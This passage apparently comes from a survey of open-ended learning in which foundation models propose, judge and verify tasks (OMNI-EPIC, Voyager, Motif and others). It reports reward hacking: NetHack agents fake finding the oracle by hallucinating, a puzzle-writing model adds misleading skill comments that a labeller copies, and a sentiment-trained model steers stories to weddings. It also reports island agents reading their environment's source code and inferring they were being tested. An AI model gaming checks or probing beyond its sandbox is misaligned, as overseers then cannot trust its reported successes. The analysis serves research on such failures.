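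Starting from an earlier policy also helped. Across 25 tasks and five repeats, agents that started this way learned a median of 63.2% of the tasks, compared with 36.8% for agents trained from scratch. The share of tasks learned fell as the runs went on, while the advantage over training from scratch grew. Faldor and colleagues take this as a sign that the tasks were getting harder.

OMNI-EPIC also measured progress with an existing metric, which counts new environments that are neither too easy nor too hard for the agent and that it eventually solves. A second metric, introduced in the paper, counts only those that a foundation model also finds interesting. Over five training runs, OMNI-EPIC scored higher than both reduced systems on both metrics. Its own two counts were identical, as expected, because a foundation model had already approved each task as interesting before training began.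 The older metric is better evidence because it doesn't repeat the judgment used to select the tasks.

OMNI-EPIC could in principle write any environment that a computer can simulate, but so far it has written for one simulator and mainly for one simple robot. A more important limit is that it trains a separate specialist policy for each task, so no single agent has all the skills in the archive. Faldor and colleagues offer no evidence that the specialists can do anything beyond their own tasks. They suggest training one policy across all the environments as a next step, which would be a much better test of whether the curriculum produces a more capable agent.

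### Naming goals after the fact

OMNI-EPIC predicts that a task is feasible, then trains an agent on it for an hour to test the prediction. An earlier system, LMA3, mostly avoids the need for this prediction by turning things the agent has already done into goals. Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023) present it in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, where "autotelic" means that the agent sets its own goals. They built LMA3 for a text game set in a kitchen, where the agent types commands to do things such as pick up a knife or open the fridge. Each episode lasts 25 commands and starts from the same state.

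In LMA3, ChatGPT reads the log after each episode and lists up to ten things the agent achieved, whether or not the agent was trying to achieve them. It then judges whether the agent reached each goal, including the ones it just listed, in case it made some of them up. After the first 4,000 episodes, it also proposes larger goals, each made of two to four smaller ones the agent has already reached.

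For each goal, the agent stores the shortest sequence of commands that has reached it so far. To attempt a larger goal, it plays the stored sequences one after another, then tries random commands, favouring rare ones. This works only because the kitchen never changes. Colas and colleagues chose this simple method because they wanted to study how goals arise and didn't want to pay for as many model calls as a neural network would need. Even so, a run of 10,000 episodes cost about $240.

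Such a run produced about 9,000 differently worded goals, including wasting food and packing potatoes and apples into the dishwasher. ChatGPT's larger goals were all recipes of some kind and added only slightly to the variety. Variety increased more when the researchers replaced the eleven simple examples in the prompt, such as roasting a white onion, with an equal number of more elaborate ones, such as finding out whether anything is on the key holder. As with OMNI's prompts, some of the model's apparent taste came from the people who wrote the examples.

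Colas and colleagues also wrote 69 goals by hand, with hard-coded success tests, and kept them from the agent during training. Afterwards they searched its stored command sequences for ones that met these goals, and found that the agent could reach about 98% of them. Its scores before the search were lower because ChatGPT had sometimes described something else that happened in the same episode. This test doesn't rely on ChatGPT's judgment, but nearly all of the 69 goals involve applying one basic action to one object, so it provides little evidence about the thousands of stranger goals.

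### Inventing tests for a model

The same kind of loop can run without training an agent. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) uses it to find out what a foundation model can and can't do. One model, the "scientist", invents tasks for another, the "subject", and the two may be the same model. The scientist is given a random sample of earlier tasks and writes a new family of tasks in code, with instructions and a scoring method. It checks how easily the subject solves them and adjusts the difficulty. It then compares the family with its nearest neighbours in the archive and discards it unless it is "interestingly new", a phrase taken from OMNI. The subject attempts the remaining tasks several times, and the method records consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a weakness.

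With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 task families, at about ten cents each. About a fifth of the proposals were still passing the novelty check at the end of the run. The families fell into 25 groups, including puzzles, programming, creative writing and legal interpretation. GPT-4o failed some very simple tasks. When asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise each one and replace "dog" with "cat", it did the first two but left "dog" unchanged.

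The subject model doesn't learn during this process, so the tasks don't need to form a curriculum. Lu and colleagues suggest that models might one day train on challenges they set for themselves. Mistakes in the tasks and scoring would then matter more, because they would affect the model as well as the report on it.

### When one model proposes, judges and verifies

When people write the task list, they usually write the success tests too. In these systems, foundation models write the tasks and the tests, and often the same model writes both.

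| System | Proposes tasks | Judges interest or novelty | Decides success | Checks from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMNI in the kitchen | GPT-4 | GPT-4, while proposing | GPT-4's conditions, run by the simulator | The simulator's record of each object |
| OMNI-EPIC | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4o | Test code written along with the environment | The simulator; 50 people afterwards |
| LMA3 | ChatGPT | No separate step | ChatGPT | 69 hand-written goals; 100 episodes labelled by people |
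| Automated Capability Discovery | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | Code, or GPT-4o for open-ended answers | A survey of people afterwards |

The verifier may share the proposer's mistakes. In Task 25 of OMNI-EPIC's detailed run, for example, the robot is supposed to push a box against a two-metre wall, climb onto the box and jump on top of the wall. But the success test in the code passes if the robot touches the wall anywhere, so driving into it is enough. The reward has the same flaw, since it gives ten points each time the robot makes new contact with the wall.

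Faldor and colleagues argue that because the agent never trains on their success tests, the tests are less open to reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing what the designer wanted. That argument holds when the test doesn't repeat the reward's error, but in task 25 it does, so the test would approve the behaviour that the faulty reward encourages.

In OMNI-EPIC, a second model, GPT-4o, receives the full code of each new task, including the success test, but it is prompted to judge only whether the task is interesting, not whether the success test is correct. The standard for interestingness is also easy to meet, since a task qualifies if it is novel, creative or surprising, fun to watch, not too easy, or useful. Faldor and colleagues had 50 people watch videos of the robot and judge whether it had succeeded, and these judgments matched the automatic ones 72.7% of the time.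 That is a lot of disagreement for a system that builds new tasks on its record of old successes. They had also tried using a vision-language model to verify success, but found it not yet accurate enough.

Automated Capability Discovery has a similar problem, even though people found 92.2% of its tasks clear and valid. Lu and colleagues highlight one result as an example of surprisingly good spatial reasoning. GPT-4o had to identify a solid from three flat views. The front view is a square four units on each side with a triangle three units high on top, so it is seven units tall. The side view is five units tall, including the triangle. No solid fits both, at least on a plain reading. GPT-4o, which had written the task itself, answered that the solid was a square pyramid three units high from base to apex but five units high in total, which is also inconsistent. Overall, the automatic scoring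 agreed fairly well with people's judgments, but it was slightly too lenient and agreed least on the tasks people rated very difficult.

Even if a verifier's error rates stay the same, a larger share of the successes it records will be false when tasks are harder. In LMA3, ChatGPT wrongly passed about 9% of failures and wrongly rejected about 9% of successes. At those rates, if the agent reaches a goal half the time, 9% of the recorded successes are false. If it reaches the goal one time in twenty, correctly recorded successes make up 0.05 × 0.91 = 4.6% of attempts and false ones 0.95 × 0.09 = 8.6%, so about 65% of the recorded successes are false. An open-ended system is supposed to keep moving towards harder tasks, so it needs a verifier that keeps improving.

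False successes can also last. LMA3 keeps the shortest sequence that has supposedly reached a goal, so a short sequence that ChatGPT wrongly approved can replace a longer one that works. In OMNI-EPIC, a task wrongly marked as learned becomes an example for later proposals and may supply the starting policy for later training.

Running the checks as code helps because a program gives the same answer every time and reads the actual state of the simulated world, so the check doesn't rely on a model to judge whether the apple is in the fridge. OMNI's kitchen is even safer in one respect, because GPT-4 has to build its checks from properties the simulator already defines. OMNI-EPIC drops that restriction to allow a much wider range of tasks. These error rates come from models released in 2023 and 2024, and newer ones probably write more accurate tests.

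The optimization pressure on the judge is so far fairly mild. These four systems reject some proposals and show the task generator what is in the archive, but none fine-tunes the generator to get higher ratings from the judge. Zhang and colleagues expect Goodhart's law to cause trouble if designers do that.

People could catch many of the remaining errors by checking a sample of tasks during a run and correcting the archive. The surveys for OMNI-EPIC and Automated Capability Discovery took place after the tasks were finished, so they measured the errors without removing any.

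## Agents that choose their own tasks and keep a skill library

OMNI-EPIC spends about an hour training a small network on each task it invents. *VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) had already shown how to avoid that training with Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft. GPT-4 picks the agent's next task and writes a JavaScript program to carry it out. If the program works, Voyager keeps it in a skill library for later programs to reuse and build on.

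### From a log to a pickaxe

In Voyager, GPT-4 chooses tasks, writes code and checks results. Its goal in the prompt for choosing tasks is to "discover as many diverse things as possible" and become the best Minecraft player in the world. The prompt also lists the bot's inventory, its location, nearby blocks, and the tasks it has completed or failed. Health, hunger and the time of day appear only after the bot has completed fifteen tasks, which keeps the early choices simple.

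The next task must not be too hard for the bot at its current stage, and it must be "novel and interesting", which the prompt defines as finding rare resources, upgrading equipment and discovering new things. GPT-4 writes out its reasoning, then names one task in a fixed form, such as mining a given number of blocks. The prompt's sample answer for a bot with an empty inventory is to get a log of wood.

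The examples that Wang and colleagues print show how GPT-4 can reuse stored programs. Suppose the next task is to craft a wooden pickaxe, which takes three planks and two sticks. To write the code, GPT-4 receives the task, the bot's state, a set of ready-made functions and the five stored programs that look most relevant. One of these might be craftWoodenPlanks, which looks for a log of any of seven kinds and turns it into four planks. GPT-4 can call this program instead of writing new code to make planks.

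The new program then runs in the game, and GPT-4 receives any error messages and a log of what happened. In one case, GPT-4 had tried to craft an acacia axe. The error message showed that Minecraft has no such item, so GPT-4 rewrote the program to make a wooden axe. In another case, the log showed that the bot was two planks short of making sticks, so the next version of the program fetched the wood first.

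As the critic, GPT-4 receives the task and the bot's state after the program has run. One example in the critic's prompt is a bot that has a crafting table, six planks and four sticks but no pickaxe. The correct verdict is failure, with advice to craft the pickaxe from three planks and two sticks. The critic's advice goes into the prompt for the next version of the code. After four unsuccessful versions, Voyager lists the task as failed and GPT-4 chooses another, though it can return to the failed one later.

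When the critic approves a program, the cheaper GPT-3.5 writes a short description of it, and Voyager stores the program under an embedding of that description. For each later task, GPT-3.5 suggests an approach, and Voyager retrieves the five programs whose descriptions best match the suggestion and the latest feedback from the game. In a test on 309 samples, the five included the right program 96.5% of the time. New programs can call stored ones. In one printed example, a program for mining cobblestone, the material for a stone pickaxe, first checks for a wooden pickaxe and calls the pickaxe program if the bot has none.

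The critic approves a program after one run, so an approved program can still fail under other conditions. For example, if the bot has no log, the printed version of craftWoodenPlanks mines one but never checks which kind it got, then tries to craft planks of an undefined type and fails. Presumably the bot already had a log when the critic approved the program. The critic is also given only the final state, not what changed. Its examples treat a full hunger bar as proof that the bot has eaten, so a bot that was never hungry would also pass. Wang and colleagues mention the opposite mistake, in which the critic sometimes missed a success because it did not recognise spider string as a sign that the bot had beaten a spider.

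### Interest without reward

Voyager trains no weights and uses no numerical reward. GPT-4's judgment of which tasks are interesting affects the agent only by determining which programs get written. Each approved program makes some other tasks easier, and the record of completed tasks makes GPT-4 less likely to propose them again. Wang and colleagues describe this as a form of novelty search inside the prompt.

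Goodhart's law is a minor concern for Voyager. The agent revises its code until the critic approves, but it gets only four attempts, far fewer than the millions of steps in reinforcement learning.

The critic also limits which tasks can count as interesting. It reads only text, so the prompt for choosing tasks rules out building, placing, planting and trading, which would be hard to verify from the bot's status. Much of what people enjoy in Minecraft is building, so this rule alone makes Voyager's curriculum quite different from a typical player's interests.

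### How Voyager compared with other agents

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT, three general methods for getting language models to act, which they adapted to Minecraft. They told these baselines to explore the world and get as many items as possible, and ran each agent three times, for up to 160 rounds of prompting per run. Voyager collected 63, 58 and 67 different items. AutoGPT collected 11, 22 and 25, while ReAct and Reflexion never collected more than five. Voyager also travelled 2.3 times as far as the baselines and crossed between five and twelve types of terrain per run, compared with one to four for AutoGPT.

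The table gives the average number of rounds an agent took to make its first tool from each material. ReAct and Reflexion never made a tool.

| Agent | Wood | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | Never |
| Voyager without the skill library | 7 | 9 | 29 | Never |
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102, in one run of three |

On these figures, Voyager reached wooden tools 15.3 times as fast as AutoGPT and iron tools 6.4 times as fast. The exact multiples are somewhat doubtful. Wang and colleagues give AutoGPT's iron figure as 135 ± 103 over three successful runs, but three runs that all finished within 160 rounds and averaged 135 can't vary that much. One of AutoGPT's three item lists also contains no tools. Some of its runs may have continued past 160 rounds, or the table may come from different runs. Either way, Voyager was clearly much faster.

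To test whether the library was useful elsewhere, Wang and colleagues put the bot in a new world with an empty inventory and asked for four items: a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword, a bucket of lava and a compass. Voyager succeeded in all twelve attempts and averaged 18 to 21 rounds, depending on the item. Without the library it succeeded in eleven of twelve, but took 26 to 36 rounds. AutoGPT failed every time on its own and succeeded four times out of twelve when it could use Voyager's library.

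The programs transfer, and even help a different agent. But for Voyager, the library mostly saved time, and most of its successes came from the cycle of writing, running and checking code. The experiment has little bearing on judgments of interestingness, because people chose the four items.

### What the programming interface supplies

A single function call in Voyager's version of Minecraft can carry out several steps. The function mineBlock finds blocks of a named type within 32 blocks of the bot and has the bot walk to them, dig them out and pick them up. Another function has the bot hunt down a named animal or monster and collect what it drops. The bot receives the names of nearby blocks as text, so it never has to recognise a tree visually. If it dies, it comes back to life nearby with its inventory intact, and it automatically takes back its crafting table and furnace after each program.

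Wang and colleagues therefore do not compare Voyager with agents that play from screen pixels. For the same reason, Voyager's 63 items are not comparable with the 82 that a neural network learned to obtain in the same game under OpenAI's learning-progress curriculum.

GPT-4 also starts with knowledge that a newly initialised network lacks. Minecraft players have written extensively about recipes and the order in which to make things, and even GPT-3.5 had enough knowledge of the game that giving it a Minecraft wiki was optional. Much of what looks like discovery by the agent is therefore reuse of what players had already found. This knowledge was imperfect. GPT-4 sometimes proposed crafting a copper sword, which did not exist in the game, and tried to burn cobblestone as fuel.

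### Replacing the curriculum

Wang and colleagues tested each component by removing or replacing it and counting the items the bot found. Replacing GPT-4's choice of task with a random one caused the largest drop they report, 93%. The random curriculum drew from 101 items that Voyager had obtained, so every task was possible in principle. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to some tasks being too hard when the bot attempts them out of order.

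They also tried a hand-written curriculum of ten steps, from mining three logs to mining a diamond. The bot found fewer different items with it than with GPT-4's curriculum, which they attribute partly to the fixed steps not taking the bot's current situation into account. That may be true, but the comparison can't show it, because the ten steps involve only about a dozen different items. A bot that follows them will do badly on a count of different items however well the steps suit its situation. A fairer comparison would use a list that an experienced player had written for variety.

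As in OMNI's kitchen, no version asked GPT-4 only for feasible tasks, so it is unclear how much asking for novel and interesting ones helped. Asking only for feasible tasks might have worked nearly as well, or it might have led the bot to repeat a trivial task, such as mining dirt, for 160 rounds.

Removing the critic cut the number of items Voyager found by 73%, because it no longer had a good way to decide when to move on and when to try again. Without the skill library, progress levelled off in the later stages. Code quality also mattered, as Voyager found 5.7 times as many items with GPT-4 writing the programs as with GPT-3.5.

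### Adding images

In *VoyagerVision*, Smyth and Suglia (2025) set out to lift the restriction on building. They replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o, which accepts images, and added a screenshot from the bot's point of view to the prompt for each of the three roles. They also rewrote the prompts to make the aim building as many diverse things as possible, and to define "novel and interesting" as a small step forward from what the bot had built before. GPT-4o then proposed structures, whereas Voyager had proposed ores and tools, so here too the prompt largely determined what counted as interesting.

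Smyth and Suglia first chose the structures themselves and gave the bot ten attempts at each, half in flat worlds and half in ordinary ones. They inspected the results and counted 7 poles, 6 staircases, 2 walls, 2 pyramids and 1 working portal, or 18 successes in 50 attempts, 12 of them in flat worlds. The critic marked 20 attempts as successes, because two of the four pyramids it approved were wrong. The overall error was small, but both mistakes were on one of the harder structures.

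When the bot chose its own tasks, it completed 2.75 different structures in 50 rounds, averaged over twelve runs. The structures were fairly simple and resembled the ones in the first test. About 39% of its building tasks succeeded.

The original Voyager could build with human help, although Smyth and Suglia describe it as incapable of building. Its prompt told it not to build, but Wang and colleagues got it to build a house and a portal by having a person act as the critic or break the job into steps. VoyagerVision added images but also changed the model and the prompts, and no version had the building prompts without the images. The critic probably needs to see a wall to judge it, but how much the images help in choosing or planning what to build is unknown.

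Adding screenshots made little difference to how well the bot gathered resources. With GPT-4o in place of GPT-4, the bot needed 11 rounds to make a wooden pickaxe, compared with 6 for the original, and it made an iron one in only two of three runs. With screenshots, it needed 9 rounds for the wooden pickaxe and still made the iron one in two of three runs. Smyth and Suglia suspect that the original prompts suited GPT-4 better than GPT-4o.

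### Choosing tasks outside a game

Minecraft suits a self-directed agent because each new material suggests the next thing to make. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) put an agent in a much plainer setting, a directory of files. The agent used Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and could write and run code and list, read and write files. They took a standard loop of planning, acting and observing and added a stage before it in which the model proposes its own task. A file carried information from one run to the next, and the system prompt encouraged curiosity.

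The agent solved its own tasks very well, but the tasks were not very adventurous. Over many unsupervised runs it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a temperature converter, checkers for leap years, prime numbers and palindromes, and several programs for detecting perfect and square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues point out that these are common exercises in the model's training data. This is a problem for the idea that a model absorbs human interest from human text. People have written many palindrome checkers, mostly because a course required it. A model that proposes what is common in its training data will often propose what people found useful to teach, which isn't the same as what they found interesting.

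The agent also sometimes proposed tasks it had already finished, because it had failed to record finishing them or had recorded the result without the task. Its tasks were most varied when the prompt encouraged it to store the task, the action and the outcome together. When a user asked for more novelty, the next tasks changed accordingly, but the agent didn't write the request down and soon forgot it. It explored its files only if the system prompt encouraged it to, and then it often reread the same ones.

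These observations come from watching an agent that runs on one small model, without counts or comparisons. Nachkov and colleagues blame the model's lack of training in choosing tasks and propose training it to do so with reinforcement learning. A larger model might not need that training.

### Nobody asks for a task

Cloos and colleagues used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, and left out the stage for proposing tasks. Their thirteen agents on the island received the word "Begin", and whenever one stopped, an automatic message prompted it to continue doing whatever it wanted. Every hour the island reset and the agent lost its working context, keeping only its files. These included a record of events and notes on what it had learned. The notes serve the same purpose as Voyager's skill library, but no critic checks them.

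The researchers measured what the agents did by watching replays, drawing up a list of activities and having Claude Opus 4.7 label the transcripts. The agents started identically but behaved very differently. Eight reached the island's highest point. One spent nearly the whole run laying out pictures on the ground, including a butterfly, an anchor and a sailboat. Each hour it checked its list of past pictures to choose a new one. Some also rested, answering the automatic messages with a single full stop.

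Cloos and colleagues then ran a better test of whether any of this was useful. They gave each agent an hour on each of four new goals and compared it with a fresh copy that had no notes. When asked to get objects onto the highest point, the experienced agents placed 10.3 on average and the fresh ones 3.5. When asked to build as many five-block towers as possible, eight of the thirteen experienced agents built more than two, compared with two of the thirteen fresh ones. The experienced agents were also better at throwing a block onto the highest point, but not at building one tall tower.

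The island has twelve loose blocks, enough for only two of the five-block towers. To build more, an agent has to discover that throwing the rock hard creates new blocks. When the researchers erased every mention of this trick from one agent's notes, the agent built two towers instead of six, and its scores on the other goals didn't change. Six agents also discovered that a block flies much higher if the agent throws it in mid-jump, which the island's designers hadn't known. These results are good evidence that the agents learned from activities they chose themselves. But no group spent the thirty hours on a set curriculum, so the results don't show that agents learn more from choosing their own activities than from assigned practice.

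Unchecked notes can also do harm. The agent that drew pictures had recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing, with advice not to waste time on it. It never got onto a raised platform in thirty hours or in later tests. Another agent believed it had to throw blocks into place to build a tower, and it built taller towers once the researchers deleted that belief. Voyager's critic might have caught some of these errors, but it only judges whether a task succeeded, so it wouldn't notice that the agent had wrongly given up on a task.

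It is harder to tell how much the agents' choices came from the model itself. Five more agents ran with a much shorter system prompt and without the file that described them as curious and easily bored. They took up about the same range of activities, which suggests the persona had little effect. But the template for their notes still included instructions to label unverified claims as hypotheses and to record what would confirm or refute them, so it is hard to call their experiments wholly unprompted.

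The choice of model mattered more. Five agents built on GPT-5.5 and five built on Kimi K2.6 had the curious persona but still did far fewer kinds of things. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, and they spent more of their time resting or tidying files than the Claude agents did. The coding software around each model also differed, so the model may not fully explain the difference.

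In early runs, some agents also took an interest in things the researchers hadn't intended. They read the source code that defined the island, or came across other agents' runs and began to interact with them. Some worked out from the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment and wrote notes about what it might be testing. Cloos and colleagues then confined each agent to a sandbox with no network access except to its own island.

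## Reward learned from a model's preferences between events

Voyager and the later agents use a model's judgments to decide what to do next, but no reward depends on them. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) turns such judgments into a reward in NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987. The player fights monsters, collects items and descends through levels, which NetHack generates anew for each game. It displays a short message, such as "The door opens," on 10% to 20% of its screens, and Motif uses these messages as captions.

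The judge compares two captions at a time and picks the better one rather than playing the game itself, on the theory that evaluating behaviour is often easier than producing it. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024) later found support for this theory in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*. They had GPT-4o choose the actions itself in four kinds of environment, and it matched agents trained on the preferences of less capable models only in a set of web tasks. Language models were also fairly poor at telling an action's real result from a random one, so they were apparently better at judging which events are good than at working out how to bring them about.

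### From pairs of messages to a reward

To collect events for Motif to compare, Klissarov and colleagues trained ten ordinary reinforcement-learning agents for a billion steps each to maximise their NetHack score, and recorded 100 episodes from each agent every 100 million steps. They drew about 500,000 pairs of observations from these recordings. To judge each pair, they prompted Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, to describe what it knew about NetHack, state the goal of the game, analyse the messages in both observations and name the message more likely to lead to progress. The model could also choose neither.

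One example pairs a message about a staircase up and an orcish helmet with the message "It's solid stone." Llama 2 chose the first, which is reasonable, since a helmet is useful. But it also gave as a reason that the staircase might lead deeper into the dungeon, when a staircase up leads the other way. Klissarov and colleagues present this answer as a sign of foresight. The answer also shows that a sensible preference can rest on a bad reason, and only the preference is passed to the next phase.

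In the second phase, a small neural network learns to give each message *m* a score *r*(*m*) that fits the judge's choices. The scores imply a probability that the judge will prefer message *a* to message *b*:

*P*(*a* over *b*) = e^*r*(*a*) / (e^*r*(*a*) + e^*r*(*b*))

Only the difference between the scores matters. If "The door opens." scores 2 and "It's solid stone." scores 0, the predicted probability that the judge prefers the door is 0.88. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average of a cross-entropy loss, which for each pair is

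- −log *P*(*a* over *b*) if the judge chose *a*
- −log *P*(*b* over *a*) if the judge chose *b*
- the average of the two if it chose neither.

With the scores above, the loss is 0.13 if the judge chose the door and 2.13 if it chose the stone, so a surprising choice changes the scores much more. If the judge chose neither, the loss is smallest when the two scores are equal.

The network can score messages that the judge never compared, which matters because an agent plays for billions of steps. But its only input is the message, so it gives "You kill the newt!" the same score whether the agent is healthy or about to die.

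In the third phase, a new agent trains on the scores. Klissarov and colleagues first normalise them, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, and then compute

judged reward = *r*(*m*) / *N*(*m*)^*k* if *r*(*m*) is at least ε, and 0 otherwise

Here *N*(*m*) is the number of times the message has come up in the current episode, and *k* sets how fast the reward for repeats shrinks. The threshold ε is the median score, so messages in the lower half of the score distribution get no reward. This removes some noise from the judge's mistakes, but it also discards most of the judge's negative ratings, so a message rated very badly is penalized no more than a dull one.

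Suppose "The door opens." has a normalised score of 1.2. With an illustrative exponent of *k* = 1, the agent's first four rewards for it are 1.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. The rewards shrink, but their total grows without limit, so an agent with enough time could still accumulate a large reward by opening and closing one door. Motif uses *k* = 3, which gives 1.2, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.02, so all the repeats in an episode add at most about 0.24.

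This prevents the agent from collecting the same reward endlessly, but the count applies to the message's wording rather than to the event. A second door produces the same message as the first, so it earns an eighth as much even if it leads somewhere new. Killing a newt and then a gecko produces two different messages, so the second kill earns its full reward.

Motif failed when Klissarov and colleagues removed the count. The judge favoured messages about weapons and armour, which human players pick up and use, but the agent couldn't use them with the actions available in that version of the game. The agent got stuck in endless loops seeking these items. OMNI avoids this problem because a task the agent can't do shows no learning progress. Motif doesn't check feasibility, so it depends on the count, a hand-written novelty rule, to make the agent move on.

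### Progress or interest?

Motif's prompts describe the model as a judge of "good gameplaying and progress" and never mention interest. They instruct it to prefer agents that maximise the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs.

The method still belongs with the others because its standard also comes from what people have written, in this case about NetHack, rather than from a hand-written formula. A designer could reward interesting events by changing only the question in the prompt. The two standards also overlap in a game about exploring, and the judge gives some of its highest ratings to messages about opened doors and hidden passages.

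Interestingness and progress don't overlap completely. A player might be fascinated by a strange event that doesn't help win the game, but a judge of progress should rate that event low. Motif's results are therefore better evidence that a model's preferences can work as a reward than that those preferences match what people find interesting.

### Results in NetHack

Agents trained only on the reward learned from the model's preferences got a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself, and agents trained on both did better still. One likely reason is that the score rewards agents for rushing downwards, where they meet monsters they can't yet handle, while the learned reward made agents better at surviving.

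The score still had some influence on the judged reward. The prompt included an instruction to favour it and listed three ways to raise it, and the recorded messages came from agents trained on it. Klissarov and colleagues tested the prompt's influence by removing the hints. The agents still did well, although the hints helped significantly. Llama 2 could therefore work out what good play in NetHack involves without the hints, which is the best evidence in the paper that the judge contributed knowledge of its own.

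The recordings didn't have to show skilled play either. Discarding every pair with a message from an episode that scored above 700 made little difference. A cut-off of 400 ruined the results, but it also left only a few tens of thousands of pairs, so the cause may have been too little data.

The other tasks give a reward only when the agent reaches a particular place. On the easiest, reaching the second dungeon level, Motif learned faster than random network distillation, a standard curiosity bonus, but ended up slightly behind it. Agents trained on the task reward alone never reached the third or fourth level, and neither did agents with the curiosity bonus, while Motif made significant progress on both tasks. In the hardest task, the agent has to find the oracle, a character who lives several levels down. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations.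 Motif succeeded about 30% of the time when it combined the task reward with the reward learned from the model's preferences.

With Llama 2 as the judge, agents succeeded more often on the third-level task as the model grew from 7 billion to 13 billion to 70 billion parameters. This probably reflects the smaller models' limited knowledge rather than a benefit from size itself. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, reran Motif with the newer Llama 3.1 and found no significant difference between its 8-billion and 70-billion versions on the score and oracle tasks. Judging messages from the first few levels of a well-known game may require little knowledge beyond what the 8-billion version already has.

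### Why reward an opened door?

A novelty bonus rewards an agent when it reaches somewhere new. The agent must then work out which of its earlier actions got it there, which is the credit assignment problem. Motif can reward one of those earlier actions directly, such as opening a door, because the judge's preferences reflect the fact that doors tend to lead somewhere.

Suppose an undiscovered room lies 50 steps beyond a closed door, finding it earns a reward of 1, and the agent discounts future reward by 1% per step. If the agent reliably goes through doors it has opened, the value of the state with this door open, meaning the expected future reward from there, is 0.99^50, or about 0.61. An agent trained with a novelty bonus has to find the room several times before it learns that the open door is valuable, whereas Motif gives it some reward as soon as the door opens.

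Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues found the same pattern in a small grid world with a key, a locked door and a goal. The reward learned from a model's preferences singled out picking up the key and opening the door, and the agent learned much faster than with a reward only at the goal. Across three environments, this kind of reward also correlated better with the values learned by well-trained agents than with those learned by beginners. In Wordle, its correlation with the values of a nearly optimal player was almost perfect. The judges in these tests were asked about progress towards a goal, so the results show foresight about that goal but are weaker evidence about discovery in general.

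A drawback of rewarding promising events is that the agent receives the reward even if they lead to nothing. In the example, the agent gets its reward for opening the door whether or not it walks through. A system could subtract the same amount when the agent closes the door, but Motif relies on the count to remove the incentive to repeat the event.

### Hallucinating the oracle

When Klissarov and colleagues looked at how Motif's agents were finding the oracle, they saw that the agents almost never left the first level. The agents had instead learned the following routine:

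1. Survive, often for thousands of turns, until a yellow mold appears. This is a stationary monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. Kill the mold and eat its corpse at once. The agent now hallucinates, and monsters appear to it as other, randomly chosen characters.
3. Find another monster and don't attack it, even if it attacks.
4. Stay alive until the monster happens to look like the oracle.

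The program that runs the task checks whether a character next to the agent looks like the oracle, but not whether the agent is hallucinating, so it declares the task complete.

Agents trained on the task reward alone never discovered this. They rarely had the chance, because the routine requires surviving for a long time, winning a fight and showing some restraint. The agent learned to survive and fight from the judged reward, and the judge also happened to rate some offers to eat a fresh corpse highly. Once the agent had succeeded by chance, the task reward probably became the stronger influence. A success gives a task reward of 50 with a weight of 10, while the judged reward has a weight of 0.1, so one success counts as much as 5,000 messages with a judged reward of 1.

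Klissarov and colleagues call this *misalignment by composition*: an agent that optimises either of two rewards alone behaves acceptably, but an agent that optimises their sum does something the designers didn't want. Klissarov and colleagues suspect it could also happen elsewhere, for example in chatbots.

The term understates the fault in the task reward. The reward's success check was wrong from the start, and agents trained on it alone behaved acceptably only because they were too weak to exploit it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of stories about unexpected behaviour in AI systems, treats the case as familiar reward hacking by a more competent agent. (It puts the success rate at 40%, above the figure in the original paper.) On this view, any method that made the agent equally capable might have exposed the same fault.

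The wording of the judge's prompt also made a difference, so competence isn't the whole explanation. Klissarov and colleagues wrote a second version with nearly the same meaning. It uses "messages" instead of "descriptions", asks the judge to comment on its uncertainty, and asks which message shows improvement instead of progress. With this prompt and the same faulty check, the agent went down through the dungeon and looked for the real oracle.

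The most likely explanation is that the task has two solutions and the agent settles on whichever it first learns to reach reliably, so a slight change in the judge's preferences could decide between them. The two prompts gave similar results on the score task, where many kinds of play earn points. A prompt that works well on a broad task could therefore still have surprising effects on a narrow one. Nobody could have predicted from reading these two prompts which would lead to the hallucinogen.

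Designers also use the prompt to rule out particular behaviour in advance. *MaestroMotif* (2024) uses the same kind of preferences, from Llama 3.1 70B, to make a separate reward for each of several NetHack skills. Its prompt instructs the judge to refuse, above all else, to anger the player's god.

Correcting the success check is a more direct remedy. When success counted only if the agent wasn't hallucinating, Motif with both rewards still found the oracle, though less often than before. This is much better evidence of exploration than the original 30%. But that original success rate had looked like a breakthrough, and the researchers knew what to correct only because they had watched the agent play.

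On the original oracle task, agents trained with the 70-billion-parameter judge succeeded much more consistently than those trained with smaller judges. If they also succeeded by using the exploit, the larger judge made it more reliable.

However, the agent exploited the task's check, not the judge. Motif only partly supports the expectation that Goodhart's law applies most strongly when a model's judgments are the reward. The agent's endless loops without the count are an example of Goodhart's law. Klissarov and colleagues also noticed that the judge tended to prefer longer messages. An agent could in principle exploit this preference, but it can't write the messages and can only cause events for which the game already has text.

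An agent that writes the text being judged has far more freedom to exploit the reward. Dharna and colleagues recount a case at OpenAI in which a language model trained on a reward for positive sentiment learned to steer every story towards a wedding party. They also describe a system in which one model writes programming puzzles and another labels the skills each puzzle needs. The first model began adding comments that attributed impressive skills to trivial code, and the second copied them into its labels. The researchers stopped this by showing the labelling model only the code, without the comments. NetHack's fixed messages happened to give Motif similar protection.

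### Labelling events during training

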